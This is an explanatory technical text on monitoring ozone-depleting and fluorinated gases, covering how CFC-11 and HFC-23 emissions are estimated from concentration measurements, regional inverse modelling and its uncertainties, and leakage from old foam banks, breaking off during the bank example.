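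A set of primary standards defines a calibration scale. Scripps completed seven of these scales between 1993 and 2016. When a new scale replaces an old one, scientists can multiply the old readings by a conversion factor without measuring the air again.

Repeated measurements of the same tank typically agree to within 0.2 per cent for CFC-11 (about 0.5 ppt out of 230 at 2016 concentrations) and 0.7 per cent for HFC-23 (about 0.2 ppt out of 29). These random errors mostly cancel over hundreds of readings, but an error in the calibration standard shifts every reading in the same direction.

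A constant error in the calibration standard has little effect on the trend. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) puts global HFC-23 at 35.9 ± 0.9 ppt in 2022 and 36.8 ± 0.9 ppt in 2023. From those figures alone, it would be hard to be sure that the concentration had risen, but the report gives the increase as 0.97 ± 0.04 ppt, presumably because both years share most of the 0.9 ppt uncertainty.

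A calibration standard that slowly changes is a bigger problem than one with a constant error. If a tank lost 0.2 per cent of its CFC-11 each year unnoticed, the readings would drift upwards by almost 0.5 ppt a year, as if someone were releasing an extra 11,000 tonnes annually.

NOAA makes its own standards, which helps because two networks that shared standards could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Prinn and colleagues compared the NOAA and AGAGE results at shared sites, where NOAA fills flasks near AGAGE's instruments. For CFC-11 between 1993 and 2017, NOAA's values were on average only 0.07 per cent lower, and the relationship between the two sets of values stayed steady to within 1 per cent. An error in one laboratory's standards is therefore unlikely to explain a large, lasting change in CFC-11 that appears in both records.

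The networks' measurements agree less well for carbon tetrachloride. NOAA's values were 3.5 to 4 per cent higher than AGAGE's in the late 1990s but only about 1.5 per cent higher by 2013–2017, so NOAA's record showed the gas declining faster. The AGAGE scientists oppose adopting a single worldwide standard for each gas because comparing the networks' results would no longer reveal such problems.

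HFC-23 measurements have had less independent checking. NOAA's 2015 list of gases with regularly published flask results did not include HFC-23, and the scientific panel's global surface figures for the gas come from AGAGE.

### A check from space

The Canadian satellite SCISAT provides a separate check on HFC-23. Its ACE-FTS instrument (Atmospheric Chemistry Experiment Fourier Transform Spectrometer) observes the sun through the edge of the atmosphere at sunrise and sunset. Each gas absorbs particular infrared wavelengths, so scientists can calculate how much of it is present from how much light is missing at those wavelengths. They need laboratory data on how strongly HFC-23 absorbs light, but they don't need tanks of standard air.

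Montzka and colleagues report that HFC-23 rose by an average of 1.03 ppt a year between 2012 and 2024 according to ACE-FTS, and by 1.07 ppt according to AGAGE. The averages are close even though the satellite figure is for altitudes of about 9.5 to 15.5 km between 30° north and 30° south, while AGAGE's is for the surface. The difference of 0.04 ppt a year corresponds to about 0.5 kt of HFC-23, far less than the 2023 emission gap of 11.4 to 12.8 kt. A mistake in AGAGE's measurements is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap.

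ACE-FTS can't replace the ground stations, though, because its averages can't be used to find a particular plant. By the time HFC-23 reaches the altitudes where the satellite measures it, winds have mixed together gas from many places.

### Air from the past

Scientists can also measure gases in air collected decades ago. Since 1978, staff at Cape Grim have used extreme cold to collect clean air in steel tanks, expecting better instruments to come along. Researchers analysed the tanks with Medusas in 2007 and 2011 (Mühle, Adam and colleagues, *AGAGE measurements of atmospheric trace gases from archived air samples*). As a result, records for gases such as HFC-23 start long before anyone could measure them routinely, and scientists can check old production and emission figures against air from the same years.

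The archive has only one or two samples for most years before 1994. The Northern Hemisphere samples, which date from 1973 onwards, are less reliable because many come from laboratories that had not meant to keep them for this purpose. They work well for very stable gases but gave more outliers for HCFC-22 and several lesser-known CFCs. To obtain even older air, researchers have drilled into the compacted snow of Greenland and Antarctica, which traps air between its grains. They have used this air to extend the records of halons and some of the lesser-known CFCs.

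## Calculating global emissions from concentrations

The amount of a gas in the atmosphere changes each year by the amount that enters minus the amount that breaks down. If scientists know how much gas there is, how fast that amount is changing and how fast the gas breaks down, they can calculate how much entered without knowing where it came from.

### The balance

The simplest calculation treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box:

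dB/dt = E − B/τ

B is the amount of the gas in the atmosphere, in kilotonnes (kt). dB/dt is the yearly change in that amount, which is negative if the gas is declining. E is emissions in kt a year. The Greek letter τ (tau) is the lifetime in years, so B/τ is the yearly loss. If a gas has a lifetime of 50 years, one-fiftieth of it breaks down each year. Rearranging the equation gives emissions:

E = dB/dt + B/τ

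Stations measure concentrations in parts per trillion (ppt) by number of molecules, so the next step is to convert them to mass. The atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10²⁰ moles of air, and 1 ppt is a trillionth of that. A mole of HFC-23 weighs 70 grams, so 1 ppt of it is about 12.4 kt. A CFC-11 molecule is almost twice as heavy, so 1 ppt of CFC-11 is about 24.3 kt.

### HFC-23, where growth is the large term

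In 2023 the mean concentration of HFC-23 was 36.8 ppt, 0.97 ppt more than the year before. Its lifetime is about 228 years.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the atmosphere | 36.8 × 12.4 | 456 kt |
| Yearly growth | 0.97 × 12.4 | 12.0 kt |
| Yearly loss | 456 ÷ 228 | 2.0 kt |
| Emissions | 12.0 + 2.0 | 14.0 kt |

The published figure is 14.2 ± 0.7 kt (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025, *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*). Most of the uncertainty comes from the growth.

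The emissions estimate depends little on the assumed HFC-23 lifetime of 228 years. Using the 222 years given by the research institute IISD would add only about 0.05 kt to the calculated loss, and a lifetime 20 per cent shorter than 228 years would raise estimated emissions by only 0.5 kt. An error in the lifetime therefore can't explain why measured emissions are so far above reported ones.

### CFC-11, where loss is the large term

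The concentration of CFC-11 has been declining since the mid-1990s, so its growth term is negative. In 2016 the concentration was about 230 ppt and falling by about 1.1 ppt a year. The usual estimate of CFC-11's lifetime is 52 years.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the atmosphere | 230 × 24.3 | 5,589 kt |
| Yearly change | −1.1 × 24.3 | −26.7 kt |
| Yearly loss | 5,589 ÷ 52 | 107.5 kt |
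| Emissions | −26.7 + 107.5 | 80.8 kt |

*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin et al., 2021) gives average emissions for 2014–2017 of 74 kt a year from AGAGE's measurements and 80 kt from NOAA's, using a more detailed model and the same CFC-11 lifetime. Without emissions, the concentration of CFC-11 would fall by about 2 per cent a year. It was falling by only 0.5 per cent a year because emissions were replacing about three-quarters of the CFC-11 that broke down.

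The emissions estimate now depends heavily on the lifetime of CFC-11, which scientists know only roughly. Ultraviolet light destroys most CFC-11 at altitudes of 15 to 30 km. Scientists can estimate the lifetime by measuring in a laboratory how readily the molecule breaks up under ultraviolet light, then putting the result into a computer model of sunlight and winds. Such models give 55 ± 4 years. Calculations from surface measurements give about 53 years and satellite observations about 45, with wider margins of error. The accepted range is 43 to 67 years.

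The next table repeats the CFC-11 calculation with three lifetimes. In 2002–2012 the concentration averaged about 247 ppt and fell by 2.0 ppt a year. For 2014–2018 the table uses the same figures as above.

| Assumed lifetime | Emissions, 2002–2012 (kt a year) | Emissions, 2014–2018 (kt a year) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 years | 91 | 103 | 12 |
| 52 years | 67 | 81 | 14 |
| 67 years | 41 | 57 | 16 |

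Using the longest lifetime instead of the shortest lowers estimated emissions by almost 50 kt in either period but changes the rise by only 4 kt. The rise comes mainly from the slower decline in atmospheric CFC-11, which went from 48.6 to 26.7 kt a year, and this difference of about 22 kt doesn't depend on the lifetime. The lifetime affects the rise only through the yearly loss, which fell by 6 to 10 kt, depending on the lifetime, because less CFC-11 was left to break down in the later period.

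Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They calculated that average annual emissions rose by 13 ± 5 kt between 2002–2012 and 2014–2016. The full range of CFC-11 lifetimes contributed only ±1.5 kt to that uncertainty.

An error in the lifetime can therefore create or hide a steady emission gap, but it can't easily produce a sudden change. In one comparison with the emissions expected from old foam and equipment, the excess CFC-11 released in 2012–2019 was between 175 and 440 kt. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute about half of that range to uncertainty in the lifetime and half to uncertainty in the expected emissions.

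### What more boxes add

Concentrations of CFC-11 are lower in the stratosphere than in the air below because the gas breaks down there. Concentrations of HFC-23 are also lower, because air takes years to reach the stratosphere and the concentration at the surface has risen in the meantime. A single-box model ignores these differences and applies the surface concentration at every height. The error is modest, since the lower atmosphere, or troposphere, holds more than 80 per cent of the air and winds mix it well.

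Montzka and colleagues used two models that allow for these differences in their 2018 paper. The first has three boxes: the northern troposphere, the southern troposphere and the stratosphere. Air moves between the two lower boxes on a timescale of 1.1 years, and between them and the stratosphere on one of 2 years. The model places 95 per cent of emissions in the north and all loss in the stratosphere.

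The second model divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes. It splits the globe at the equator and at 30° north and south into four bands with equal amounts of air, and splits each band into three layers. The top layer begins at about 12 km. Scientists enter the monthly average for each band, and a computer finds the emissions in each band and season that best fit the measurements. In the 2018 calculation, the fit did not start from a prior estimate of emissions, so governments' reports could not influence the result.

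Using 12 boxes instead of 3 makes little difference to estimates of global emissions for recent years. The 3-box model put CFC-11 emissions at 68.9, 64.8 and 68.0 kt in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the 12-box model put them at 68.8, 64.9 and 67.2 kt. The estimates differ more in some earlier years, such as 1994, when the 3-box model gave 103.9 kt and the 12-box model gave 81.2 kt. The 12-box model's main advantages are that it uses the differences between latitudes and seasons, and that the spread of readings within each latitude band can be used to measure how well a few stations represent that band.

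### The difference between the hemispheres

Most industry is north of the equator, and air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so industrial gases are slightly more concentrated in the north. The difference grows when northern emissions increase, which gives scientists a second clue to emissions.

Calculated HFC-23 emissions fell by 16 per cent between 2018–2019 and 2023, from 16.9 to 14.2 kt a year. The difference in HFC-23 concentration between the hemispheres, another indicator of emissions, also fell, by 19 per cent between 2019 and 2023, from 1.40 to 1.13 ppt. For CFC-11, the difference widened from 1.8 ppt in 2012 to an average of 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017, then narrowed to 2.1 ppt in 2019.

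Calibration errors affect the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres much less than they affect the global trend. If a standard tank lost 0.2 per cent of its CFC-11 each year, the global trend would be distorted, but readings from both hemispheres would rise by the same percentage, so a difference of 2 ppt would be wrong by only 0.004 ppt after one year. Montzka and colleagues (2018) used only flask samples for this comparison because one laboratory instrument can analyse samples from every site.

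Slower mixing between the hemispheres could also widen the difference. It could explain the CFC-11 measurements without extra emissions only if the mixing time had increased from 1.1 to 1.7 years. Other gases would then have accumulated in the north too. The 2018 team checked HCFC-22 and HFC-134a and found that any change in the mixing time was less than 10 per cent.

The difference is less reliable as a measure of how much emissions changed. When the team plotted it against calculated CFC-11 emissions for 1978–2016, it increased by about 0.036 ppt for each additional kt/yr of emissions. On that basis, the increase in emissions of about 16 kt/yr from 2012 to 2014–2016 should have widened the difference by about 0.6 ppt, roughly half of what the stations recorded. Results from three-dimensional models also varied, some too small and some too large, depending on where the modellers placed the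 emissions and which winds they used.

### How winds can imitate emissions

Air rises into the stratosphere over the tropics, loses some of its CFC-11, and sinks back at higher latitudes. If less of this depleted air comes down one year, the surface concentration falls more slowly, even if emissions haven't changed. A box model that uses the same winds every year can match the slower fall only with higher emissions.

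One regular cause of error is the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of about 28 months in which the winds high above the equator reverse direction and then switch back. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, it typically shifts a single year's calculated CFC-11 emissions up or down by about 6 kt, and sometimes by as much as 10 kt. These errors mostly cancel over three to five years.

The 2018 team tested how much of the CFC-11 rise could have come from the winds. They ran three-dimensional models with reconstructions of the actual weather, and compared the results with the measured decline:

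- With the emissions from the 3-box model, simulated CFC-11 declined too slowly after 2012.
- When they repeated the 2012 winds in every later year, most of this mismatch disappeared, so changes in the winds had probably contributed to the slowdown.
- With the actual winds but no rise in emissions after 2012, simulated CFC-11 declined too fast, so the winds could not explain everything.

The team concluded that the true rise might be as little as half the calculated 13 kt a year. Chipperfield and colleagues later used two models and two reconstructions of the winds to correct each year's emissions. They still found a rise of 13 kt a year, this time between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017, but with a wider uncertainty of ±7 kt. They consider the earlier suggestion of a much smaller rise unlikely.

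Averaging over several years does not always remove the effect of changing winds. After 2000, an unusual change in the stratospheric circulation lasted about six years, and no climate model had predicted it. Comparing several gases helps, since a change in the winds should affect all the long-lived ones to some extent. In 2015 the trends of several gases shifted upwards together, which suggests a common cause such as the winds. In 2016 the slower decline continued for CFC-11 but not for the others.

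Climate models also predict that global warming will speed up the circulation by 2 to 3 per cent a decade, which could shorten the lifetimes of CFCs. Measurements have not confirmed this. If the lifetime of CFC-11 shortened by the same percentage and scientists didn't adjust for it, after a decade they would be underestimating emissions by 2 to 3 kt a year.

### The smallest detectable change

The smallest detectable change depends on the gas and how long scientists will wait. A common rule of thumb is to trust a change if it is at least twice its uncertainty.

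| Change in global emissions | Size (kt a year) | Size ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11, 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 | +13 ± 7 | 1.9 |
| CFC-11, 2018 to 2019 | −18 ± 6 | 3.0 |
| HFC-23, 2018–2019 to 2023 | −2.7 ± 0.9 | 3.0 |
| HFC-23, 2022 to 2023 | −0.2 ± 0.9 | 0.2 |

(The last uncertainty assumes that the errors in the two years are independent.)

The smallest lasting change in CFC-11 emissions that can be detected is therefore roughly 10 to 15 kt a year, or about a fifth to a quarter of emissions before the rise. Measurement errors add only 1.5 to 3 kt to the uncertainty of a year's emissions, so winds are the larger source of uncertainty. On its own, the rise after 2012 falls just short of the rule of thumb. The evidence for it is much stronger than this suggests because the AGAGE and NOAA records both showed it and the difference between the hemispheres widened at the same time.

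The limit for HFC-23 is about 2 kt a year. The gas is much scarcer than CFC-11, so the same percentage error in a reading corresponds to far fewer tonnes. The limit for carbon tetrachloride is evidently above 5 kt, because East Asian emissions fell by about that much between 2016 and 2019 and the global estimates did not show it.

Detection also takes time. The 2018 team needed measurements up to the middle of the following year to calculate emissions for one calendar year, partly because scientists work with 12-month averages, and an average centred on 31 December isn't complete until the end of June. In their 3-box results, CFC-11 emissions rose from 50.9 ± 2.3 kt in 2012 to 58.7 ± 5.3 kt in 2013, which could easily have been chance. The 2014 figure of 68.9 ± 2.3 kt was clearly higher, but it would not have been available until mid-2015, and one high year could still have been due to the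 winds. Waiting for three high years would have delayed detection until mid-2017, more than four years after the rise began.

Publication can add to the delay. The panel's report giving the parties the 2023 figure for HFC-23 is dated September 2025, almost a year after governments' data for 2023 were due. Some releases would never be detected. A single release of 5 kt of CFC-11 would raise the global concentration by only about 0.2 ppt, no more than the error in a yearly average.

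## Tracing emissions to regions

Scientists trace a gas to its source using the plume readings they leave out of the global average, because air that has mixed for weeks carries almost no trace of its origin. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses plume readings to trace part of the unexpected CFC-11 to eastern China.

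A station has to be fairly close to a source region to detect its emissions, because the plume spreads sideways and upwards as it travels, until the excess gas is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in clean air. If clean air contains 226 ppt of CFC-11 and an instrument measures 235 ppt as a plume passes, the excess is 9 ppt. *Atmospheric Monitoring of Substances Controlled under the Montreal Protocol*, a presentation from the Ozone Secretariat (Mylona, 2025), puts the ideal distance from the source region at less than about 1,000 to 2,000 km. In a 30 km/h wind, air takes about a day and a half to travel 1,000 km and almost three days to travel 2,000 km.

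### Following the air backwards

An excess of 9 ppt could come from a small source nearby or a large one far away. Scientists use computer models of air movement to identify which places could have contributed. The two most common in this field are NAME, which belongs to the UK Met Office, and FLEXPART.

The model releases many imaginary particles at the station at the time of the measurement and moves them backwards in time using weather records. A particle can pick up emissions only near the ground, so the model adds up the time that particles spent there. *Parametric uncertainty in complex environmental models* (2017) used a version of NAME that counted time in the lowest 40 metres, on a map with 25 km squares. Brunner, Arnold and colleagues tested four systems on European data in *Comparison of four inverse modelling systems applied to the estimation of HFC-125* (2017). These systems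 followed the air back for 5 to 19 days.

The result is a map, called a footprint, of how sensitive that one measurement is to emissions in each place, for example in ppt per kt a year. If a square on the map has a sensitivity of 0.02 and emits 3 kt a year, it adds 0.06 ppt to the reading. Multiplying each square's sensitivity by its emissions and adding up the results gives the excess the station should have measured.

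One footprint usually covers a long area upwind, so a single reading can't show where in that area the gas came from. But the wind changes, and over a year a station collects thousands of footprints that overlap in different ways. If readings are high whenever the air has crossed a certain province, and normal when it has crossed only the neighbouring ones, that province is probably the source.

### The inversion

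Scientists do this comparison for all the readings at once. In symbols, the problem is:

y = Hx + error

Here y lists the measured excesses, x lists the unknown emissions from each region, and H is a table of sensitivities from the footprints, with a row for each measurement and a column for each region. The error term covers errors in the measurements and the transport model.

The x that fits y best can include absurd values, such as large negative emissions, because air from some regions hardly ever reaches a station and almost any emissions there would fit the data. Scientists therefore start from a prior, an estimate of each region's emissions with a margin of error. The prior often comes from an inventory such as EDGAR, a global emissions database, or it may spread a total evenly over the land.

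The inversion then looks for emissions that stay reasonably close to both the prior and the measurements. Formally, it minimises

J(x) = ½(x − x₀)ᵀP⁻¹(x − x₀) + ½(Hx − y)ᵀR⁻¹(Hx − y)

where x₀ is the prior, P describes how uncertain the prior is, and R describes the errors in the measurements and the model. The first half is the penalty for departing from the prior and the second is the penalty for missing the measurements. Dividing by the uncertainties means that a departure costs little where the prior was vague. This approach is called Bayesian, after the rule of probability for updating a belief with new evidence.

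### A case with two regions

Suppose one station measures an excess of 9 ± 1 ppt. Its sensitivity is 1.0 ppt per kt/yr for region A, which is often upwind, and 0.1 ppt per kt/yr for region B, which rarely is. The prior emissions estimate for each region is 4 ± 4 kt/yr.

| Step | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Excess expected from the prior | 1.0 × 4 = 4.0 ppt | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 ppt |
| Unexplained excess | 9 − 4.4 = 4.6 ppt | (the same 4.6 ppt) |
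| Variance that the prior adds to the expected excess | (1.0 × 4)² = 16 | (0.1 × 4)² = 0.16 |
| Total variance, with 1² for the measurement | 17.16 | 17.16 |
| Correction per unexplained ppt | 1.0 × 16 ÷ 17.16 = 0.932 kt | 0.1 × 16 ÷ 17.16 = 0.093 kt |
| New estimate | 4 + 0.932 × 4.6 = 8.3 kt | 4 + 0.093 × 4.6 = 4.4 kt |
| New uncertainty | √(16 × (1 − 0.932 × 1.0)) = 1.0 kt | √(16 × (1 − 0.093 × 0.1)) = 4.0 kt |

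The estimate for region A rises from 4 ± 4 to 8.3 ± 1.0 kt, while the estimate for region B stays almost exactly at its prior. Region B alone could explain the measurement only if it emitted 50 kt, which exceeds its prior by more than 11 times the prior uncertainty. Raising region A by about 4 kt is a much smaller departure from its prior.

The estimate for region B comes from the prior, not from the atmospheric measurements. A prior often rests on the same kind of industry statistics as a government's own figures, so in a poorly covered country a top-down estimate may mostly repeat the bottom-up estimate it was supposed to check. The top-down estimate can also be badly wrong. If region A emitted 7 kt and region B 20 kt, the station would still measure 9 ppt and the inversion would give the same answer.

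One way to spot the problem is to check how much the uncertainty shrank, which was by 74 per cent for region A and by less than 1 per cent for region B. Another is to change the prior and run the inversion again. Brunner and colleagues replaced their EDGAR prior with one uniform over land. The median of their four estimates for HFC-125 changed by 2 per cent for Germany and about 7 to 12 per cent for Italy, France and the UK. For Spain and Portugal together it rose by almost half, and for Norway and much of eastern Europe the estimates stayed close to whichever prior the teams used.

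The next table changes one thing at a time in the two-region case.

| Change | Region A (kt a year) | Region B (kt a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 ± 1.0 | 4.4 ± 4.0 |
| Background 1 ppt lower, so the excess is 10 ppt | 9.2 ± 1.0 | 4.5 ± 4.0 |
| Sensitivity to region A of 0.8 instead of 1.0 | 10.1 ± 1.3 | 4.8 ± 4.0 |
| Error of ±2 ppt instead of ±1 | 7.7 ± 1.8 | 4.4 ± 4.0 |
| Prior uncertainty of ±0.4 kt instead of ±4 | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 4.1 ± 0.4 |
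| A second station, with sensitivities of 0.1 for A and 1.0 for B, measures 3 ± 1 ppt | 8.5 ± 1.0 | 2.3 ± 1.0 |

With the narrow prior, a single reading barely changes the estimate. A hundred independent readings of 9 ppt would bring region A back to 8.3 kt, so enough data can outweigh a narrow prior. But more data doesn't correct errors that all the readings share, such as those from the background and the modelled weather.

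Real inversions have many more regions. Scientists keep small map squares near the stations and merge distant ones, because the data could not separate them. Merging can put emissions in the wrong country. In one of the systems that Brunner and colleagues compared, Copenhagen fell into a large square that also covered much of southern Sweden. As a result, Denmark's prior was 32 tonnes of HFC-125, compared with 120 tonnes in another system that used the same inventory.

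### Choosing the background

The excess depends on what the station would have measured without recent emissions, which nobody can measure directly while a plume is passing. At Mace Head, scientists can use readings taken in westerly winds off the Atlantic as a guide, but air from the south or from high altitude has a different concentration to begin with. *Spatio-temporal bivariate statistical models for atmospheric trace-gas inversion* (2015), a study of British and Irish methane, used NAME to find and remove readings of such air, along with readings that very local sources might have affected. The clean level is harder to identify at mountain stations, because polluted air reaches them more often.

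Most current systems estimate the background together with the emissions. For example, they may adjust the gas concentration monthly for air entering each side of the map. The inversion can then attribute a real rise in emissions to the background, or the reverse. To avoid this, one of the four teams in the 2017 comparison kept its background fixed.

The choice of background can greatly change an emissions estimate. In one system, France's estimated HFC-125 emissions were 787 tonnes when the inversion could adjust the background and 937 tonnes when it could not. When the scientists also substituted another team's lower background, the estimate rose to 1,709 tonnes. Germany's estimate moved only from 721 to 785 tonnes in the same tests. The stated uncertainty for France was about 80 to 100 tonnes each time, so it did not reflect how much the estimate depended on the background.

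### Errors in the modelled weather

Footprints are only as accurate as the modelled weather used to calculate them. If the modelled wind direction is off by a few degrees, the inversion may place a source in the next province. The depth of the layer into which ground-level air mixes is just as important. If the real layer is 1,000 metres deep but the modelled layer is only 500, the model will predict roughly twice the concentration for each tonne emitted, and the inversion will underestimate emissions by about half. *Parametric uncertainty in complex environmental models* warns that wrong settings in a transport model can cause systematic errors and make the stated uncertainty much too small.

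Scientists try to leave out readings taken in the conditions that are hardest to model. Shallow layers are especially difficult, so some systems drop readings when the modelled layer is less than 200 metres deep. The Met Office team in the 2017 comparison used only one three-hour average a day, from the early afternoon at Mace Head and the early morning at the mountain stations. When another team selected readings in the same way, its estimate for the UK rose by about 31 per cent and its estimate for France fell by about 23 per cent.

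Mountain sites are also harder to model because the models smooth out the terrain. Jungfraujoch is 3,573 metres above sea level, well above the ground in either model. The FLEXPART teams released their particles at 3,000 metres. At that height NAME gave too much weight to nearby regions, especially France, so the Met Office team released its particles at 3,906 metres. Both adjustments were sensible, but they show how much a footprint depends on judgement.

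*Addressing uncertainties in top-down estimates of national-scale greenhouse gas emissions* (Melo, Ramsden and colleagues, 2025) compared three inversion methods on HFC-143a, which leaks from refrigeration equipment all over Europe, and PFC-218, which comes from a few point sources. National estimates for both gases were most sensitive to the choice of transport model. The PFC-218 estimates also depended heavily on the prior and on the size of the error the researchers assumed.

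### Estimating the size of the errors

The ±1 ppt error in the two-region case was an assumption. Instrument precision is easy to measure, but it is usually a small part of the total error. For HFC-134a at Mace Head, the four teams in 2017 assumed average errors between 1.2 and 3.4 ppt, although the instruments were precise to within 0.2 to 0.5 ppt. The rest was their judgement of how wrong the transport model might be.

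Hierarchical Bayesian methods reduce the need for this judgement. They treat the size of the error as another unknown, with its own prior, and estimate it from the data. If the best fit still differs from most readings by about 2 ppt, the estimated error will be near 2 ppt, and the uncertainty in the emissions increases accordingly.

A system called RHIME works this way. It allows the model error to be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.0 ppt. It describes each region's emissions as a multiple of the prior, with a skewed distribution that rules out negative emissions but allows very large ones. This version of the problem has no simple formula for its solution, so the computer tries a long sequence of possible values and records how often it visits each one.

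The method works well for scattered errors but less well for consistent ones. If the modelled mixing layer is always too shallow, halving the emissions may fit the measurements well, leaving no large mismatch to reveal the mistake.

### Ratios to another gas

Scientists can avoid some of the modelling by comparing two gases in the same plume. If both come from the same area, the wind dilutes them equally, so the ratio between their excesses stays the same:

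emissions of gas 1 = emissions of gas 2 × (excess of gas 1 ÷ excess of gas 2) × (molecular weight of gas 1 ÷ molecular weight of gas 2)

Suppose plumes from a region contain 5 ppt of extra CFC-11 for every 50 ppt of extra HCFC-22, and the region emits 20 kt of HCFC-22 a year. Its CFC-11 emissions are then about 20 × 0.1 × 1.59 = 3.2 kt a year, where 1.59 is the ratio of CFC-11's molar mass to HCFC-22's.

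The calculation requires a reliable emissions figure for the reference gas, but not the depth of the mixing layer or the wind speed. If the HCFC-22 figure is 30 per cent too high, the CFC-11 figure will be too. The two gases also have to come from roughly the same places. HCFC-22 leaks from air conditioners in cities, and if the CFC-11 comes from a few foam factories elsewhere, the ratio will change with the wind direction. Close to a factory, researchers can avoid both problems by releasing a measured amount of a tracer gas.

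Scientists can also use tracers to test the transport models. In the European Tracer Experiment (ETEX), they released a known amount of a gas and measured where it went. But such experiments are rare and cover few weather conditions. Radon, which seeps naturally from the ground, seemed like a good substitute until scientists found that its emissions vary more than they had thought. Brunner and colleagues found no source in Europe whose emissions were known well enough to serve as a benchmark for an inversion. Researchers have therefore mostly compared inversions with one another, which can't establish whether they are right.

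### How well the methods agree

In the 2017 comparison, four inversion systems used the same prior and the same 2011 measurements from Mace Head, Jungfraujoch and Monte Cimone. These were the results for HFC-125, alongside the figures governments had reported to the UN climate convention.

| Country | Reported (tonnes) | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 548 | 721 | 1,331 | 2,078 |
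| Italy | 1,169 | 1,021 | 1,125 | 2,138 |
| France | 1,234 | 787 | 1,057 | 1,483 |
| UK | 1,061 | 702 | 785 | 918 |
| Spain and Portugal | 390 | 1,076 | 1,909 | 2,849 |

The highest German estimate is almost three times the lowest. The two came from different inversion systems, with reported uncertainties of ±22 tonnes for the highest and ±196 tonnes for the lowest, so their ranges don't come close to overlapping. The uncertainty from a single inversion holds only if its assumptions are right, and in this case the assumptions were the main source of error.

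All four systems in the comparison estimated higher emissions for Germany, Spain and Portugal than those countries reported, which is decent evidence of under-reporting, though the amount is unclear. For HFC-134a, the median of the four estimates was closer to the reported figures for most countries than any single system's estimate was. Mylona's presentation lists at least two inverse models among the essentials for a new station.

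The newest comparison for these gases, *European HFC emissions evaluated with multiple atmospheric inverse models and UNFCCC national inventories* (De Longueville, Melo and colleagues, 2026), has better data. It used eleven stations, though four of them joined only in 2023 or 2024. It compared three inversion systems, each run with both the NAME and FLEXPART transport models, for the UK, Ireland, France, Germany and the Benelux countries. The systems started from the same prior emissions but assigned them very different uncertainties. For the main HFCs, one system used 10 per cent, another used 100 per cent, and RHIME used a standard deviation of eight times the prior. The six results for HFC-134a still agreed well, especially in recent years, when there were more stations.

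The two transport models still gave different results. For all HFCs together in 2023, the inversions with NAME averaged 28.8 ± 1.6 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and those with FLEXPART averaged 25.4 ± 1.0 million. Governments reported 25.7 million, which is almost exactly right if judged by FLEXPART alone but about 11 per cent too low if judged by NAME alone. A regional gap of that size is therefore weak evidence of misreporting, even in one of the best-monitored parts of the world.

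Emissions from small countries and localised sources are even harder to trace. The Benelux countries have high emissions in a small area, and the inversions could not reliably assign them to the right country. HFC-23 comes from a few plants that may release it in bursts, but these inversions assumed constant emissions throughout the year. The NAME estimate for HFC-23 in 2023 had an uncertainty of almost 40 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for HFC-134a.

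As with global totals, changes over time are usually more reliable than levels. *An inter-comparison of inverse models for estimating European CH4 emissions* (Ioannidis, Meesters and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger test, comparing nine inversion systems that used seven transport models between them. The systems disagreed widely about where prior emissions estimates were too high or too low, and the researchers said the treatment of background concentrations needed improvement. But the systems found similar declines in emissions for Europe as a whole, of about 12 per cent between 2006 and 2018. Methane also comes from wetlands and farms, so the results apply only loosely to industrial gases.

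Changes in the monitoring network can distort even trends. In the 2026 HFC study, a new station in Sicily strengthened a hotspot over Naples, and new stations in Hungary and the German Alps made Vienna stand out from its surroundings, although the emissions had presumably been there all along. The study's maps also show increases around Lyon for gases that were declining overall, and De Longueville and colleagues caution that the additional stations may explain some of these increases.

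The UK provides some evidence that inversions can find real errors in reports. The 2017 comparison put British HFC-134a emissions at about half the reported amount, and a later study using the Met Office's system found that total HFC emissions for 2008–2018 averaged 73 per cent of the total in the UK's 2020 inventory. The UK has since replaced its model of leaks from refrigeration equipment and revised its figures downwards. For 2023 it reported HFC emissions of 6.9 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and the inversions with NAME gave 6.7 ± 0.5 million.

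This test is not fully independent, because the UK includes atmospheric estimates in its inventory reports and its officials knew the direction of the discrepancy. Contact between modellers and inventory compilers is becoming more common. PARIS, the EU project behind several of the new stations, has set up a yearly exchange between the two groups, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. France has a similar discrepancy to resolve, but in the opposite direction. Its reported HFC-143a emissions for 2023 are less than half of either transport model's estimate.

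## Emissions from old foams and equipment

Some of the CFC-11 that scientists trace to a region may come from the bank, the CFC-11 still held in old foam and equipment. The Montreal Protocol does not prohibit emissions from banks, as Lickley, Solomon and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate*. An auditor therefore has to estimate the expected leakage from the bank and subtract it from the total before calling any emissions unexplained.

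### The bank from year to year

A bank changes in the same way as a stock of goods in a leaky warehouse:

next year's bank = this year's bank + new filling − leakage − destruction

New filling is the gas that goes into foam and equipment, excluding factory losses. Suppose the bank starts at 1,000 kt and leaks 3 per cent a year. For two years, factories make 25 kt a year, of which 5 kt escapes during manufacture and 20 kt goes into products. Then production stops, and from year 4 waste firms destroy 5 kt a year.

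| Year | Bank at start (kt) | New filling | Leakage | Destroyed | Bank at end (kt) | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000.0 | 20 | 30.0 | 0 | 990.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 990.0 | 20 | 29.7 | 0 | 980.3 | 34.7 |
| 3 | 980.3 | 0 | 29.4 | 0 | 950.9 | 29.4 |
| 4 | 950.9 | 0 | 28.5 | 5 | 917.4 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 917.4 | 0 | 27.5 | 5 | 884.9 | 27.5 |

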